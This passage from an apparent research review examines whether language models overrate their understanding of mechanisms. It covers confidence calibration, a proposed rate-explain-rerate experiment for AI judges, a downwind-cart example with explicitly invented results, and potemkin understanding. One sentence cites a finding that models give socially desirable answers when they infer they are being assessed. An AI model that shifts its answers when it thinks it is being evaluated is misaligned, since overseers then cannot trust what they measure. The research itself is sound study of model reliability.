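### Evidence of weak self-monitoring

A model may have some ability to detect its own uncertainty even if its ratings express that uncertainty badly. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) tested this without asking for ratings. In one game, a model could answer each question itself or pass it to a teammate whose earlier results it had seen. A model that can detect its own uncertainty should give the teammate the questions it would get wrong.

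Many models did this to some extent. After Ackerman controlled for surface signs of difficulty, such as topic and length, the correlation between choosing to answer a question in the game and having answered it correctly earlier was at most 0.3. The surface signs often predicted the models' choices at least as well as earlier correctness did, and some were misleading. For example, several models passed on questions with numerical answers, although they were better than average at those. Newer models generally did better, but the study includes none from after August 2025.

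*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, a Google DeepMind paper, reports some connection between the signal behind a model's stated confidence and what the model does. When four models were allowed to decline to answer, they declined more often on questions where their confidence had been low. Strengthening the confidence signal inside Gemma 3 27B made it decline less often, and weakening the signal made it decline more often. Stated confidence also helped predict when models would decline, even after the researchers accounted for token probabilities.

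In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) reached a more negative result with 21 open models. They compared the probabilities each model gave to the sentences in a pair with its answers when asked which sentence was grammatical. A model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of a very similar model. The findings are compatible if models have a rough signal of whether they are likely to be right but little special access to the rest of their processing.

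A rating may not reflect even that rough signal. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (Steyvers and Peters, 2025), a review, suggests that training on human preferences discourages models from expressing uncertainty, because people tend to prefer answers that sound confident. It also reports that training a model to state its confidence in single answers does not make it better at picking which of two questions it is more likely to get right. If the skill does not transfer between such similar tasks, accurate stated confidence is weak evidence that a model can rate its understanding of a mechanism.

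### The ceiling effect in small models

Cacioli (2026), in *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, asked seven small models 524 trivia questions and had them state their confidence from 0 to 100. On average, the models stated at least 95% confidence on 91.7% of the questions, a clustering at the top of the scale known as a ceiling effect. Two of them never went below 50%, whether they were right or wrong.

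Recalibration can't repair such a signal, because it can't separate answers that have the same number. Cacioli also tried ten verbal categories, from "no chance" to "almost certain". That prompt disrupted the task so badly that five of the models' accuracy fell from between 59% and 76% to below 5%.

A model may have internal information about whether its answer is right that its stated confidence doesn't reflect. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026), Gemma 3 4B gave near-maximum confidence on 97.7% of trivia questions. Its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones little better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.55, while the best probe of its internal activity reached 0.84. Cacioli then trained the model to match its stated confidence to how often it got a question right in ten attempts. The first version of this training failed because it left out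 the questions the model usually got wrong. Including them raised the AUROC to 0.77, but the model then gave a confidence of either 5% or 95% almost every time and answered fewer trivia questions correctly.

Larger models are less prone to the problem. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that one 7-billion-parameter model's stated confidence on trivia was hardly better than random numbers, with a Brier score of 0.272 against 0.275 (lower is better). A 20-billion-parameter model scored 0.120. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026), the stated confidence of Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek Flash separated right answers from wrong ones with AUROCs of about 0.94 and 0.96, but each model made fewer than ten errors on 99 questions, so these estimates are imprecise. Rewording the request for confidence without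 changing its meaning still moved 4% to 9% of answers across an 80% confidence threshold. If a judge sent only its less confident verdicts to a person, the wording of the request would therefore affect which ones it sent.

All of these studies measured models' confidence in their answers. Small models might rate their understanding at 7 out of 7 just as readily, but that would need a separate test.

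### Three hard cases

A model might rate its understanding 7 out of 7 every time. If its explanations of three devices score 7, 5 and 3, it overrates its understanding by 0, 2 and 4 points, an average of 2. That average is correct, and a person who trusted the ratings would be misled. But all the variation comes from the explanation scores, and the ratings contain no information about which device the model understands. Its re-rating drop is always zero, so the drop cannot show whether the model noticed a gap. Average overrating therefore needs to be reported with a measure of whether ratings rise and fall with explanation scores. Ratings for facts such as national capitals would show whether the model gives everything a 7.

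A second model gives a perfect textbook explanation of the zip. It rates its understanding at 7 and the explanation also scores 7, so its overrating is zero. But when someone describes a zip whose slider moves normally while the teeth behind it stay open, the model can't suggest that the slider has worn too wide to press them together. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) points out that people usually take a human expert's fluent explanation as a sign of understanding, and questions whether a language model's explanation is the same kind of evidence. The formula compares the model's rating with its explanation, so it would miss any overrating that shows up only when the model has to use what it has explained. This matters for judges because they have to apply their understanding to new arguments. Rozenblit and Keil's original procedure included a question that tested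 understanding of the mechanism, and a version for models needs a separate score for such questions.

The third model lowers its rating in response to cues that modesty is expected. It rates its understanding at 6, writes an explanation that scores 6, and then lowers its rating to 3, so its overrating goes from 0 to −3. Repeating the question may act as a cue, as it may for people. Martorell and Bianchi cite Salecha and colleagues (2024), who found that models shift towards socially desirable questionnaire answers when they can infer that they are being assessed. A drop caused by finding gaps should be larger after worse explanations, whereas a drop caused by modesty could be the same after a good explanation, a bad one or an unrelated task. The formulas can describe this model accurately only if researchers report both.

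### The case for making judges explain

The argument for having a judge explain a mechanism before it rules rests on four premises, each of which faces a serious objection.

1. The judge overrates its understanding of the mechanism in dispute. Strong judges may not, since *Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* (2025) found that weaker models overestimated their ability on programming questions while stronger ones were better calibrated or even underconfident.
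2. Trying to explain exposes the gap to the judge. A model may not see its own mistakes, and in *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026), models reviewing their work on problems with invented laws of physics claimed to have made no error in 22 of the 30 trials that contained one.
3. The exposed gap lowers the judge's confidence. The judge might instead treat the explanation it has just written as further support for its answer.
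4. Lower confidence improves the judge's verdicts. A judge can become less sure and still pick the same answer, or become easier for a dishonest debater to persuade.

Measuring overrating tests the first premise directly. A re-rating drop is evidence about the second and third premises together, but only if it is larger after worse explanations. Neither formula tests the fourth premise, because testing it requires verdicts on questions with known answers.

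Explaining could also help by bringing up a fact the judge had not used, a possibility the four premises leave out. Better verdicts after explaining would therefore not confirm the premises, and explaining could still be useful if one of them were false.

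## The human experiment adapted to a language model

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have asked a language model to rate its understanding of a mechanism, explain the mechanism and then rate its understanding again, so whether models show the illusion of explanatory depth is an open question. The experiment would be inexpensive to run, since the same model can be tested thousands of times and carries nothing over from one conversation to the next. Researchers have also tried most of its parts separately.

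### The nearest published studies

In *Have (A)I Seen this Before?*, Deshpande, Cerezci and colleagues (2026) had models assess their own knowledge of 15 topics and compared the results with experts' ratings. The models generally agreed with the experts more closely when they ranked the topics than when they scored each one from 1 to 5. Agreement was closest when a model compared each document with others that experts had already scored, with rank correlations between 0.74 and 1.0. But a model can rank topics correctly and still rate every one two points too high. The models also did not have to explain the topics, so the study can't show whether their explanations would have deserved the ratings.

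Other studies include an explanation or a second rating, but not the whole sequence. Asgari Taghanaki and Monteiro (2025), in *Explain-Query-Test*, had models write about a topic, turn the text into questions and then answer them, without rating their understanding. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) compared models' confidence before and after they answered questions, but didn't have them explain mechanisms. *Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* compared six models' confidence with their results in 37 programming languages, also without explanations. *Overconfidence without Understanding* tested the illusion, but in 102 university students, some of whom first got explanations from a chatbot.

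### Choosing the items and anchoring the scale

The items should include both devices, such as a zip, and natural phenomena, such as tides. People rating their understanding of a zip can confuse knowing its purpose with knowing how it works, but tides have no purpose. Rozenblit and Keil found the illusion for natural phenomena too, although *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* notes a hint in their data that it was smaller than for devices. If a model overrates its understanding of devices only, it may be misreading the question as one about purpose.

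Facts and procedures serve as controls, because people's ratings of these fall little or not at all. If a model overrates its knowledge of these too, it is overconfident in general rather than only about how things work. National capitals would be too easy for a current model, so the facts should be obscure enough for it to get some wrong. Experimenters could group them in sets of six, such as the founding years of six small colleges, and score each set as one plus the number right, so that scores range from 1 to 7 like the ratings.

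Items are easy to put in the wrong group. Wilson points out that several of Roeder's follow-up experiments included an item that was really a procedure, which made the results hard to interpret. A simple check is whether the question is about what a person does or what the parts do.

The original procedure used sample explanations of a crossbow to teach people the scale. A model may recognise the crossbow from the published studies, so a new example, such as an electric kettle, is safer. A level 1 explanation might be that the kettle switches itself off when the water boils. A level 4 explanation would add that steam reaches a heat-sensitive switch. A level 7 explanation would describe a disc made of two metals that expand by different amounts, so the steam makes the disc snap into the opposite curve and push the electrical contacts apart. The people scoring the explanations should use the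 same examples, so that a 5 means roughly the same to them as to the model.

The wording of the question also needs care. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* reports an experiment in which 329 students rated their understanding of 41 devices, each shown in a photograph. The average rating was 5.37 among students who saw the devices whole and 4.22 among those who saw them with their parts exposed, although nobody had explained anything. A vague first question could therefore inflate a model's first rating. An earlier study by Alter and colleagues, described in the same paper, suggests that asking about a device's parts could help. When researchers asked people how well they understood how the parts of a ballpoint pen enable it to work, people gave lower first ratings and changed them less afterwards.

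### Rating, explaining and rating again

For each item, the experiment has six steps.

1. The model reads the sample explanations and rates its understanding of the item from 1 to 7, without explaining it.
2. It writes a step-by-step explanation, up to a fixed length, of how each event causes the next.
3. It rates its understanding again.
4. It answers a diagnostic question, which should be hard to get right without understanding the mechanism.
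5. It gives a final rating before anyone tells it whether its answer was right.
6. People who know the mechanism score the explanation from 1 to 7 without seeing the ratings.

Experimenters could adapt two prompts from *Beyond Calibration* (2026) for the ratings. In the first, the model estimates its chance of solving a problem correctly before attempting it, with the instruction "Do not solve it at all". In the second, the model sees the problem again with its answer and estimates how likely the answer is to be right. For a mechanism, the instruction in the first prompt would be not to explain the mechanism yet.

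That instruction may not be enough for models that reason at length before they reply. Such a model could work through the whole mechanism before giving its first rating, and the experiment would miss the drop. Wilson reports that Johnson and colleagues found that reflecting on an explanation lowers people's ratings, though by less than writing one. Experimenters should switch off this reasoning for the first rating, or read it and exclude the runs in which the model explains the mechanism to itself.

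Each item should have its own conversation. Meyers and colleagues had people re-rate all six items on one page, and Wilson objects that this invites people to compare the item they explained with the others. In *A Two-Effects Model of Explanation on Exposing the Illusion of Understanding*, the drop in ratings disappeared when the list included common procedures. Neither problem arises if the model never sees the rest of the list.

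A drop in a single conversation is not enough to show that the first rating was wrong. *CALIBER* (2026) makes this point about confidence in answers. If x is the question, z the model's reasoning and y its answer, then confidence before the task estimates

P(right | x)

and confidence afterwards estimates

P(right | x, z, y).

A model's ratings before and after it writes an explanation estimate different things, because the second depends on that particular explanation. Suppose a model explains tides in four separate conversations, and its explanations score 6, 6, 6 and 2. A first rating of 5 is an accurate forecast, since 5 is the average score. After the bad explanation, a second rating of 2 is also accurate. The rating has dropped by three points in that conversation, although the model never overrated itself. Experimenters should therefore collect several explanations of each item and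 compare the first rating with their average score.

The experimenters should write the diagnostic questions themselves. In *Explain-Query-Test*, each model wrote its own questions, which makes it easy to test many topics. But a model that misunderstands tides could write a question based on its mistake and then give an answer consistent with that mistake.

### What each control rules out

The simplest control is to have the model copy out an irrelevant text between the two ratings, the same length as its explanation would have been. This rules out the effects of answering the same question twice and having a longer conversation. Meyers and colleagues found that people's ratings also fell after copying a text.

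Extra text may have the opposite effect on models. In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 to judge the size of the error in forecasts of a household's weekly electricity use, and to rate their confidence from 1 to 5. For some judgments the models received a written explanation of the forecast, and for others they received an explanation of a different forecast.

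| Explanation shown | Right judgments | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 3.81 |
| The right forecast | 47.9% | 3.95 |
| A different forecast | 45.8% | 3.90 |

The differences in accuracy were well within what chance would produce. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that the presence of text raised confidence regardless of its content. Their data suggest this but do not establish it, because the rise after a mismatched explanation just missed the conventional threshold for significance. If any explanation-like text makes a model more confident, that rise could hide a real drop in confidence. A mismatched explanation is therefore worth including in this experiment alongside the plain irrelevant text.

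In another control, the model explains an unrelated mechanism, such as a quartz watch, before it re-rates its understanding of tides. If its rating falls as far as it does after explaining tides, the model is rating itself lower in general, rather than responding to a gap in what it knows about tides. People's ratings of one device also fall after they explain an unrelated one, and Meyers and colleagues found no sign that the size of the drop depended on how similar the two devices were.

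In one condition, the model lists reasons for believing its answer without explaining how anything works. This tests whether any writing about the subject has the same effect as explaining the mechanism. Listing reasons can make people more confident in a view, and a judge's ordinary chain of thought may often be closer to a list of reasons than to a mechanistic explanation.

The model could also read another model's explanation instead of writing its own. If reading changes its ratings and verdicts as much as writing does, the information in the text is enough to cause the change, and writing the explanation adds nothing. The other model's explanation should score about the same as the model's own, since a much better one could teach it the answer.

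Finally, experimenters can ask for the second rating in the same conversation or in a new one. In the same conversation, the model's input includes its earlier rating, so it may repeat that rating, or lower it because being asked again suggests it was too high. The model may also stick to the explanation it has written. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) found that a model's internal activity just after an answer was more closely related to whether the model would later keep that answer than to whether the answer was right. If the same is true of explanations, the second rating could stay high even after a poor explanation.

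The experimenter can show the model its explanation in a fresh conversation, without the earlier rating or any mention of who wrote it. If the rating drops only in the original conversation, the model is probably reacting to the repeated question. If it drops only in the fresh one, the model can recognise a poor explanation but does not lower its rating when it knows the explanation is its own. Repeating the rating in another fresh conversation, with no explanation, measures how much the ratings vary by chance.

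### Adding a verdict

The experiment needs questions with known answers to test whether explaining improves judging. The judge sees a question about a mechanism, two possible answers, and a short argument for each. The true answer is counterintuitive and the false one is intuitive. The judge gives a verdict before and after explaining the mechanism. The arguments stay the same in every run, but the answers swap places in half of the runs to control for any bias toward the first answer.

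A judge that has given a verdict may defend it later. With people, researchers can avoid this only by asking some participants for their opinion once, at the end, as Fernbach and colleagues did. With a model, they can copy the conversation, ask for a verdict in the copy, and continue the original without the request.

Counterintuitive truths are a hard test for a judge that relies on what sounds familiar. *Flying Pigs, FaR and Beyond* (2025) notes that models reason better about statements that fit their training, much as people find an argument more convincing when they already believe its conclusion. A truth that surprises people may still be familiar to a model that has read about it many times, so experimenters have to find questions that the judge itself often gets wrong. They should then run the experiment on new answers to those questions, because some of the original errors will have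 been bad luck, and accuracy will rise on a second attempt whatever the judge does in between.

Each question also needs to be paired with one whose counterintuitive answer is false. Otherwise, a judge that only became more willing to accept surprising answers would seem to have improved. Researchers call this willingness the judge's criterion. The aim is instead to improve its discriminability, which is its ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

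### A cart that outruns the wind

A cart with a large propeller can roll straight downwind faster than the wind, without a motor or a battery. Rick Cavallaro and John Borton built one called Blackbird, and in July 2010 Cavallaro reached 27.7 miles per hour in a 10-mile-per-hour wind, in a test supervised by the North American Land Sailing Association. This is counterintuitive because once the cart reaches the speed of the wind, the air is still relative to it and seems unable to push it any faster.

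The cart's wheels turn its propeller, which pushes air backwards. If the wind blows at 10 metres per second and the cart moves at 15, the ground passes under the cart at 15 metres per second, but the air meets it at only 5. Power is force times speed, so if turning the propeller holds the wheels back with a force of 100 newtons, the wheels supply 100 × 15 = 1,500 watts. If the machinery and the propeller waste half of that, the other 750 watts can push against air moving at 5 metres per second with a force of 750 ÷ 5 = 150 newtons. That is 50 newtons more than the force holding back the wheels, so the cart can speed up if friction and air resistance on its frame total less than 50 newtons. The energy comes from the wind, which the propeller slows down.

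A judge with only a rough idea of how the cart works may give the plausible but wrong explanation that the wind turns the propeller like a windmill and the propeller drives the wheels. This is wrong because when the cart is moving at wind speed, no air flows past the propeller to turn it.

A good diagnostic question is about the cart on a treadmill in a room with still air. Someone holds the cart until its propeller is up to speed and then lets go. Does the cart move forward, or does the belt carry it back? It moves forward, because relative to the belt the still air is a tailwind, and the cart is already moving as fast as that wind. A judge that relies on the windmill explanation should get this wrong, since the room has no wind to turn the propeller.

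The results below are invented. In each of 100 conversations, a judge rates its understanding of the cart and gives a verdict. The experimenters then make five copies of each conversation and continue each copy with a different task, so the first ratings and verdicts are the same in every row.

| Task between the ratings | First rating | Second rating | Drop | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
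| Explains the cart | 5.8 | 4.6 | 1.2 | 40% | 55% |
| Explains a quartz watch | 5.8 | 5.1 | 0.7 | 40% | 44% |
| Copies an irrelevant text | 5.8 | 5.4 | 0.4 | 40% | 45% |
| Lists reasons for its verdict | 5.8 | 6.0 | −0.2 | 40% | 37% |
| Reads another model's explanation | 5.8 | 5.5 | 0.3 | 40% | 54% |

The judge rates its understanding of the cart at 5.8 before explaining it and 4.6 afterward, a re-rating drop of 1.2 points. Its explanations score 3.1 on average, so it overrates its understanding by 2.7 points before explaining and by 1.5 points afterward. Copying a text accounts for 0.4 points of the re-rating drop, and explaining the watch adds 0.3, which leaves 0.5 points that depend on explaining the cart itself.

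The judge's share of correct verdicts rises by 15 percentage points after it explains the cart and by 5 after it copies the text, which is the control, so the gain over the control is 10 points. Reading another model's explanation produces a gain of 9 points over the control. Most of the improvement could therefore come from the information in an explanation, whoever wrote it.

Even the 10-point difference might be chance, because with 100 verdicts in each row, the difference between 55% and 45% has a standard error of about 7 points. Four times as many conversations would halve that error, but only for this one cart. Experimenters need to test many different mechanisms to learn about judging in general.

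The partner question asks whether the moving cart could keep itself going if the wind died. The surprising answer is again yes, but this time it is false. At 15 metres per second in still air, the same 750 watts give a force of only 750 ÷ 15 = 50 newtons, less than the 100 newtons holding back the wheels, so the cart slows down. Suppose the judge's accuracy on this question starts at 90% and falls to 80% after it explains the cart, but stays at 90% if it copies the text instead. Its average accuracy over the two questions is 67.5% after either task. Compared with copying, explaining made the judge 10 percentage points more likely to accept the surprising answer on each question, whether or not that answer was true.

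### What different results would mean

| Result | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| Little or no overrating | The judge has no illusion to correct on these items |
| Overrating, but no drop | The judge doesn't notice that its explanation is poor, or its ratings are stuck near the top of the scale |
| An equal drop after copying a text | Answering the question twice lowers the rating, and explaining adds nothing |
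| An equal drop after explaining something unrelated | The judge has become more modest about everything |
| A larger drop after worse explanations | Explaining has revealed specific gaps |
| A drop, but the same verdicts | Explaining doesn't improve the judging, though people might use the ratings to decide which verdicts to check |
| Better verdicts on both kinds of question, but no drop | Explaining brought up useful facts without changing how the judge rates itself |

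The final rating helps with the second row. If a judge lowers its rating only after trying the diagnostic question, using the explanation may have revealed a gap that writing it did not.

A judge may also say that it has discovered gaps in its understanding, but this is weak evidence that it has. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six frontier models that had misjudged a writer's age explained their mistakes in 603 separate sessions. They almost never blamed the text or the set-up, but the model most affected by the bias behind the mistake also described that bias most fluently. The study did not test whether such an explanation improves the next judgment, and it suggests giving the model a new case in the same conversation to find out. A second mechanism question would serve the same purpose here.

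### Models that have read the human studies

Most models' training data probably includes papers and articles about the illusion of explanatory depth. A model that recognises the experiment may lower its rating because people do. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues, 2025) shows how misleading a match with human results can be. An earlier study had found a correlation of 0.95 between people's moral judgments of 464 scenarios and those of GPT-3.5. Schröder and colleagues changed the meaning of 30 of these scenarios by altering a few words, or sometimes a single letter.

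In one scenario, someone cuts off an elder's beard "to shame him", and the new version changed "shame" to "shave". People's average rating rose from −2.94 (strongly immoral) to 0.48, while GPT-4's hardly changed, from −3.90 to −3.82. Newer models may well respond to the change, but experimenters still can't assume that a model whose answers match people's on published material is responding to it for the same reasons.

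The facts and procedures in the list can't rule out imitation, because the published studies also report that people's ratings of these items hardly fall. A model copying the human results could lower its ratings for zips and leave them unchanged for capitals. It would be much harder for copying to produce drops that match the quality of the model's explanations, especially for devices that no study has used. Experimenters could also ask the model, in a separate conversation, to predict how people's ratings of each item would change. If the changes in its own ratings match those predictions more closely than they match its explanation scores, it is probably imitating people.

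Another precaution is to disguise the task. Experts could list the ten steps that a full explanation of the cart should contain, and the model could predict how many of them it will include. After explaining, it would estimate how many it did include. This version looks less like the published experiment, and the prediction and the score both count the steps included.

### High ratings and memorised explanations

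If a model rates nearly everything at 7, you can't tell from its ratings which explanations are poor. Cacioli (2026), in *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery*, found something similar when 20 models had to keep or withdraw each of their answers. Five kept nearly all their answers, right or wrong. DeepSeek R1 withdrew more than 90% of its answers, although nearly all of them were right. Eight models were much more selective, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 withdrew its wrong answers 39 percentage points more often than its right ones.

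Experimenters could offer the model the same choice, to keep its explanation or withdraw it, and compare how often it withdraws good and bad ones. They could also ask which of two mechanisms it understands better, since Deshpande and colleagues found that rankings worked better than scores. Both questions can show whether a model that always rates its understanding 7 can still distinguish what it understands well from what it understands poorly, but neither measures overrating.

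Explanation scores can also reach the top of the scale. A strong current model can probably explain a zip almost perfectly from memory, and if its rating and score are both 7, the experiment cannot reveal an illusion. Even the downwind cart is well documented online. Using obscure mechanisms, or familiar ones with a part changed, can reduce this problem. For example, experimenters could reverse the cart's drive, so that the air turns the propeller and the propeller turns the wheels.

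This reversed cart can't outrun a tailwind. At 15 metres per second in a 10-metre-per-second wind, it would move through the air at 5 metres per second, so the air would have to push back on the propeller with 150 newtons to supply 150 × 5 = 750 watts. Even if the machinery wasted none of that power, the wheels could push the cart forward with only 750 ÷ 15 = 50 newtons, so it would slow down. A model that has memorised that unreversed carts can outrun a tailwind, without knowing why the direction of the drive matters, may give the wrong answer.

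### Scorers that share the judge's mistakes

Scoring thousands of explanations by hand is expensive, so experimenters will want a model to score at least some of them. They should first check its scores against people's. *Practice Less, Explain More* (2026) did this for explanations of calculus problems, testing whether GPT-5.1 could apply the same standard as people when scoring them 0, 0.3, 0.7 or 1. Experimenters could convert such a score q to the seven-point scale with 1 + 6q, which gives 1, 2.8, 5.2 and 7. The gaps of about two points between these scores would make small amounts of overrating hard to measure.

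Model scorers also have preferences that could favour other models' writing. In *How Well Can LLMs Simulate Real Learner Evaluations of Educational Feedback?* (2026), models tended to overrate feedback that covered many points or used arrows and symbols, which did not necessarily make it more useful to learners. They sometimes invented reasons for a score, such as agreement with a teacher's explanation. Such a model could give a high score to a long, well-organised account of the cart that left out how the wheels drive the propeller.

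A mistake that the scorer shares with the judge is harder to detect. If both models have learned the false explanation that the wind turns the cart's propeller, the scorer might give the judge's explanation a 6 where an expert would give it a 3. A judge that first rated its understanding at 5.8 would then appear to underrate itself by 0.2 points instead of overrating itself by 2.8, and the results would not show the illusion. Using a scorer from a different company may not help, since both models could have learned the mistake from the same websites. Experimenters can test for shared mistakes by mixing in explanations with known errors, including the claim that the wind turns the propeller, and checking whether the scorer marks them down.

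## Whether models can do what their explanations describe

Language models often define a concept correctly and then fail to use it. In the best-known study, seven models gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time but failed 27.5% to 40% of the tasks that used those concepts, depending on the kind of task. The case for making judges explain assumes that a judge overrates its understanding and that trying to explain exposes the gap. The finding bears on both premises but challenges the second more, because a correct explanation contains no error that would alert the judge to the gap.

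### Why a fluent explanation can hide a gap

A person who can't explain how a zip works usually gets stuck partway and can see that something is missing. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) says that people's confidence "collapses" at this point. That is an exaggeration, since the drop is usually small, but getting stuck is still real evidence that they don't fully understand the zip.

A model rarely gets stuck like this. It has learned from a vast number of good explanations, and it can write in the same style whether or not it can apply what it writes. It can keep to that style even when explaining an error it knows it made. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, DeepSeek V4 had to explain its mistakes after learning the right answers, and it opened 108 of its 114 explanations by thanking the user. The paper concludes that such explanations are better read as a genre of plausible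 text than as a record of how the model reached its judgment. However, the model was explaining its own behaviour, not how a mechanism works.

There is still a good reason to treat explanations as evidence of understanding. *Understanding Understanding* (2024) defines understanding a subject as being able to answer questions about it. Nobody can ask every such question, but one explanation in effect answers many similar ones. Someone who explains how each tooth of a zip slots between two others has also more or less explained what happens when a tooth is missing. An explanation works as a test of understanding only if the explainer can work out those further answers.

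### Keystones and potemkins

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) starts from how exams work. An examiner asks a few of the many possible questions about a concept and infers from the answers whether a student understands it. This inference is reasonable because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of predictable ways. For example, someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables, instead of 5, 7 and 5, will define a haiku that way and make the same mistake when writing one.

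To make this exact, they treat an interpretation of a concept as a function f that labels every relevant text x as valid (1) or invalid (0). The correct interpretation is f*. A keystone is a minimal set of questions, S, that a person can answer entirely correctly only by having the correct interpretation. A model has potemkin understanding if

f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, but f ≠ f*.

A model can pass a test that would show that a person understands a concept, and still misunderstand the concept itself. Each case it gets wrong is called a potemkin, after the sham Potemkin villages. An exam designed for people is a reliable test of a model's understanding only if models misunderstand concepts in the same ways people do.

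In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. It then had to complete the third line of a poem with a word that rhymed with "out", and chose "soft". When the researchers asked whether the two words rhyme, it correctly answered that they don't.

### Seven models and 32 concepts

The researchers chose 12 literary techniques, 9 concepts from game theory and 11 psychological biases. Seven models defined every concept, and the researchers graded the 224 definitions themselves. Where a definition was correct, they looked at how well the model used the concept in three kinds of task:

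- Classifying: the model says whether an example is a true instance of the concept.
- Generating: it writes an instance that meets certain constraints, such as a game in which only one player has a strategy that is always better than the alternatives.
- Editing: it changes an example so that it becomes an instance or stops being one.

The potemkin rate measures how often a model fails these tasks after defining the concept correctly. Overall it was 0.55 for classifying and 0.40 for both generating and editing. These figures make classifying look like the hardest task, but it was the one where models made the fewest mistakes. A model that guessed would classify half of the examples correctly, so the researchers doubled the error rate to make guessing score 1:

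potemkin rate = 2 × (1 − accuracy)

A rate of 0.55 therefore means an accuracy of 1 − 0.55/2 = 0.725, so the models misclassified 27.5% of the examples. Guessing is little help in generating or editing, and the researchers left those rates alone, so 0.40 means that 40% of attempts failed. (The conference version by Mancoridis and colleagues gives the overall classification rate as 0.44, but the seven models' rates in the same table average 0.55.)

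Doubling the error rate makes sense if a model knows some answers and guesses the rest. Half its guesses will be right, so the doubled rate is the share of questions on which it guessed. A judge choosing between two debaters can also be right half the time by guessing. But the doubled figure is still misleading beside the other two, because it isn't a share of wrong answers.

One definition may be too easy a keystone, since a teacher would also want to see a student apply the quadratic formula a few times. The researchers therefore tried stricter keystones, which required correct classifications as well as a correct definition. They then tested whether the model answered all ten of a further set of classification questions correctly. Its success rate rose from 0.19 after a correct definition alone to 0.40 after a correct definition and four correct classifications. The test is demanding,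 since a model with 90% accuracy and unrelated errors would pass only 35% of the time. Even so, a correct definition and four correct uses were weak evidence that a model would go on using the concept correctly.

### Whether a model notices that it has failed

A model might have a mistaken but consistent idea of a concept, or it might contradict itself. To find out which, the researchers had nine models write five true and five false examples of each concept. They then asked each model, in a separate query for each of its examples, whether the example was an instance of the concept. The models' answers contradicted their original labels 11% of the time, which the researchers doubled to get an incoherence score of 0.22.

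The table below covers the seven models that took both tests, with the doubled figures converted back to ordinary percentages.

| Model | Misclassified examples | Failed to generate an instance | Disagreed with its own examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.5% | 38% | 32% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24.5% | 23% | 30.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 28.5% | 43% | 9.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 28.5% | 38% | 6.5% |
| Qwen2-VL | 33% | 62% | 6.5% |
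| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27% | 41% | 4.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 23.5% | 39% | 2% |

GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 failed at generating instances about equally often, but GPT-4o disagreed with its own examples 16 times as often as DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before answering. Such disagreement is at least a sign that something is wrong, and DeepSeek-R1 would seldom have produced it. The comparison is rough, because the generating task had extra constraints and a model could fail by breaking one of them while getting the concept right. But it suggests that a more consistent model can be less likely to detect its own mistakes, because it accepts them when it checks its answers.

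A second, automated procedure also had models check themselves, starting with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects. When a model answered one correctly, it wrote five related questions, answered them, and graded its answers. It also had to write a subtly wrong version of each answer and grade that, so a model that approved everything would do badly. The grades differed from what they should have been 31% of the time, or 0.62 after doubling.

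Mancoridis and colleagues call this a lower bound on potemkins, because a model may also approve a wrong answer that it believes is right. But the bound may not hold, because the prompt told the grader to accept only answers that were completely correct, including the reasoning, and the grader could have rejected some for slips unrelated to the concept.

In one of their examples, a Claude model correctly identified people who share great-grandparents but not grandparents as second cousins. It then wrote a question about two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers, and answered that they were third cousins. This is right, since they share great-great-grandparents, but the model marked the answer wrong when grading it. A judge that checks its own work can therefore reject a correct answer, and a drop in its confidence would not always mean that it had found a real gap in its understanding.

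### Questions drawn from a model's own explanation

For Explain-Query-Test, Asgari Taghanaki and Monteiro took 20 concepts from each of the 14 subject categories of MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, and tested five models, including GPT-4o and o1-preview. The procedure has three steps:

1. The model writes a detailed explanation of a concept, covering its background, principles, applications and examples.
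2. It turns the explanation into multiple-choice questions with an answer key, and rewords each question three times.
3. It answers the questions without seeing the explanation.

This gave 20 questions per concept, counting the reworded versions. Asgari Taghanaki and Monteiro report a "significant gap" between the models' explanations and their answers, but they show its size only in bar charts by model and category and give no overall number. The drop was larger in subjects such as biology and psychology, where models had done well on MMLU-Pro, and smaller in law and engineering, where they had done worse.

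These drops compare accuracy on the new questions with accuracy on MMLU-Pro. Nobody scored the explanations, so the study doesn't directly measure the gap between how well a model explains something and how well it uses the explanation. Accuracy may also have dropped because the new questions are harder. MMLU-Pro questions have one right answer, while the new ones can have several, and a sample question on graph theory has ten options, five of them correct. If an answer counts as right only when it selects every correct option and no others, a model that judges each option correctly 95% of the time would get about 60% of such questions right.

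Scores on the two tests had a correlation of 0.361 (p = 0.003). The association is unlikely to be due to chance, but it accounts for only about 13% of the variation in scores. Asgari Taghanaki and Monteiro suggest that the method could rank models without an outside test. The correlation is weak support for that, and it doesn't show what the new questions measure.

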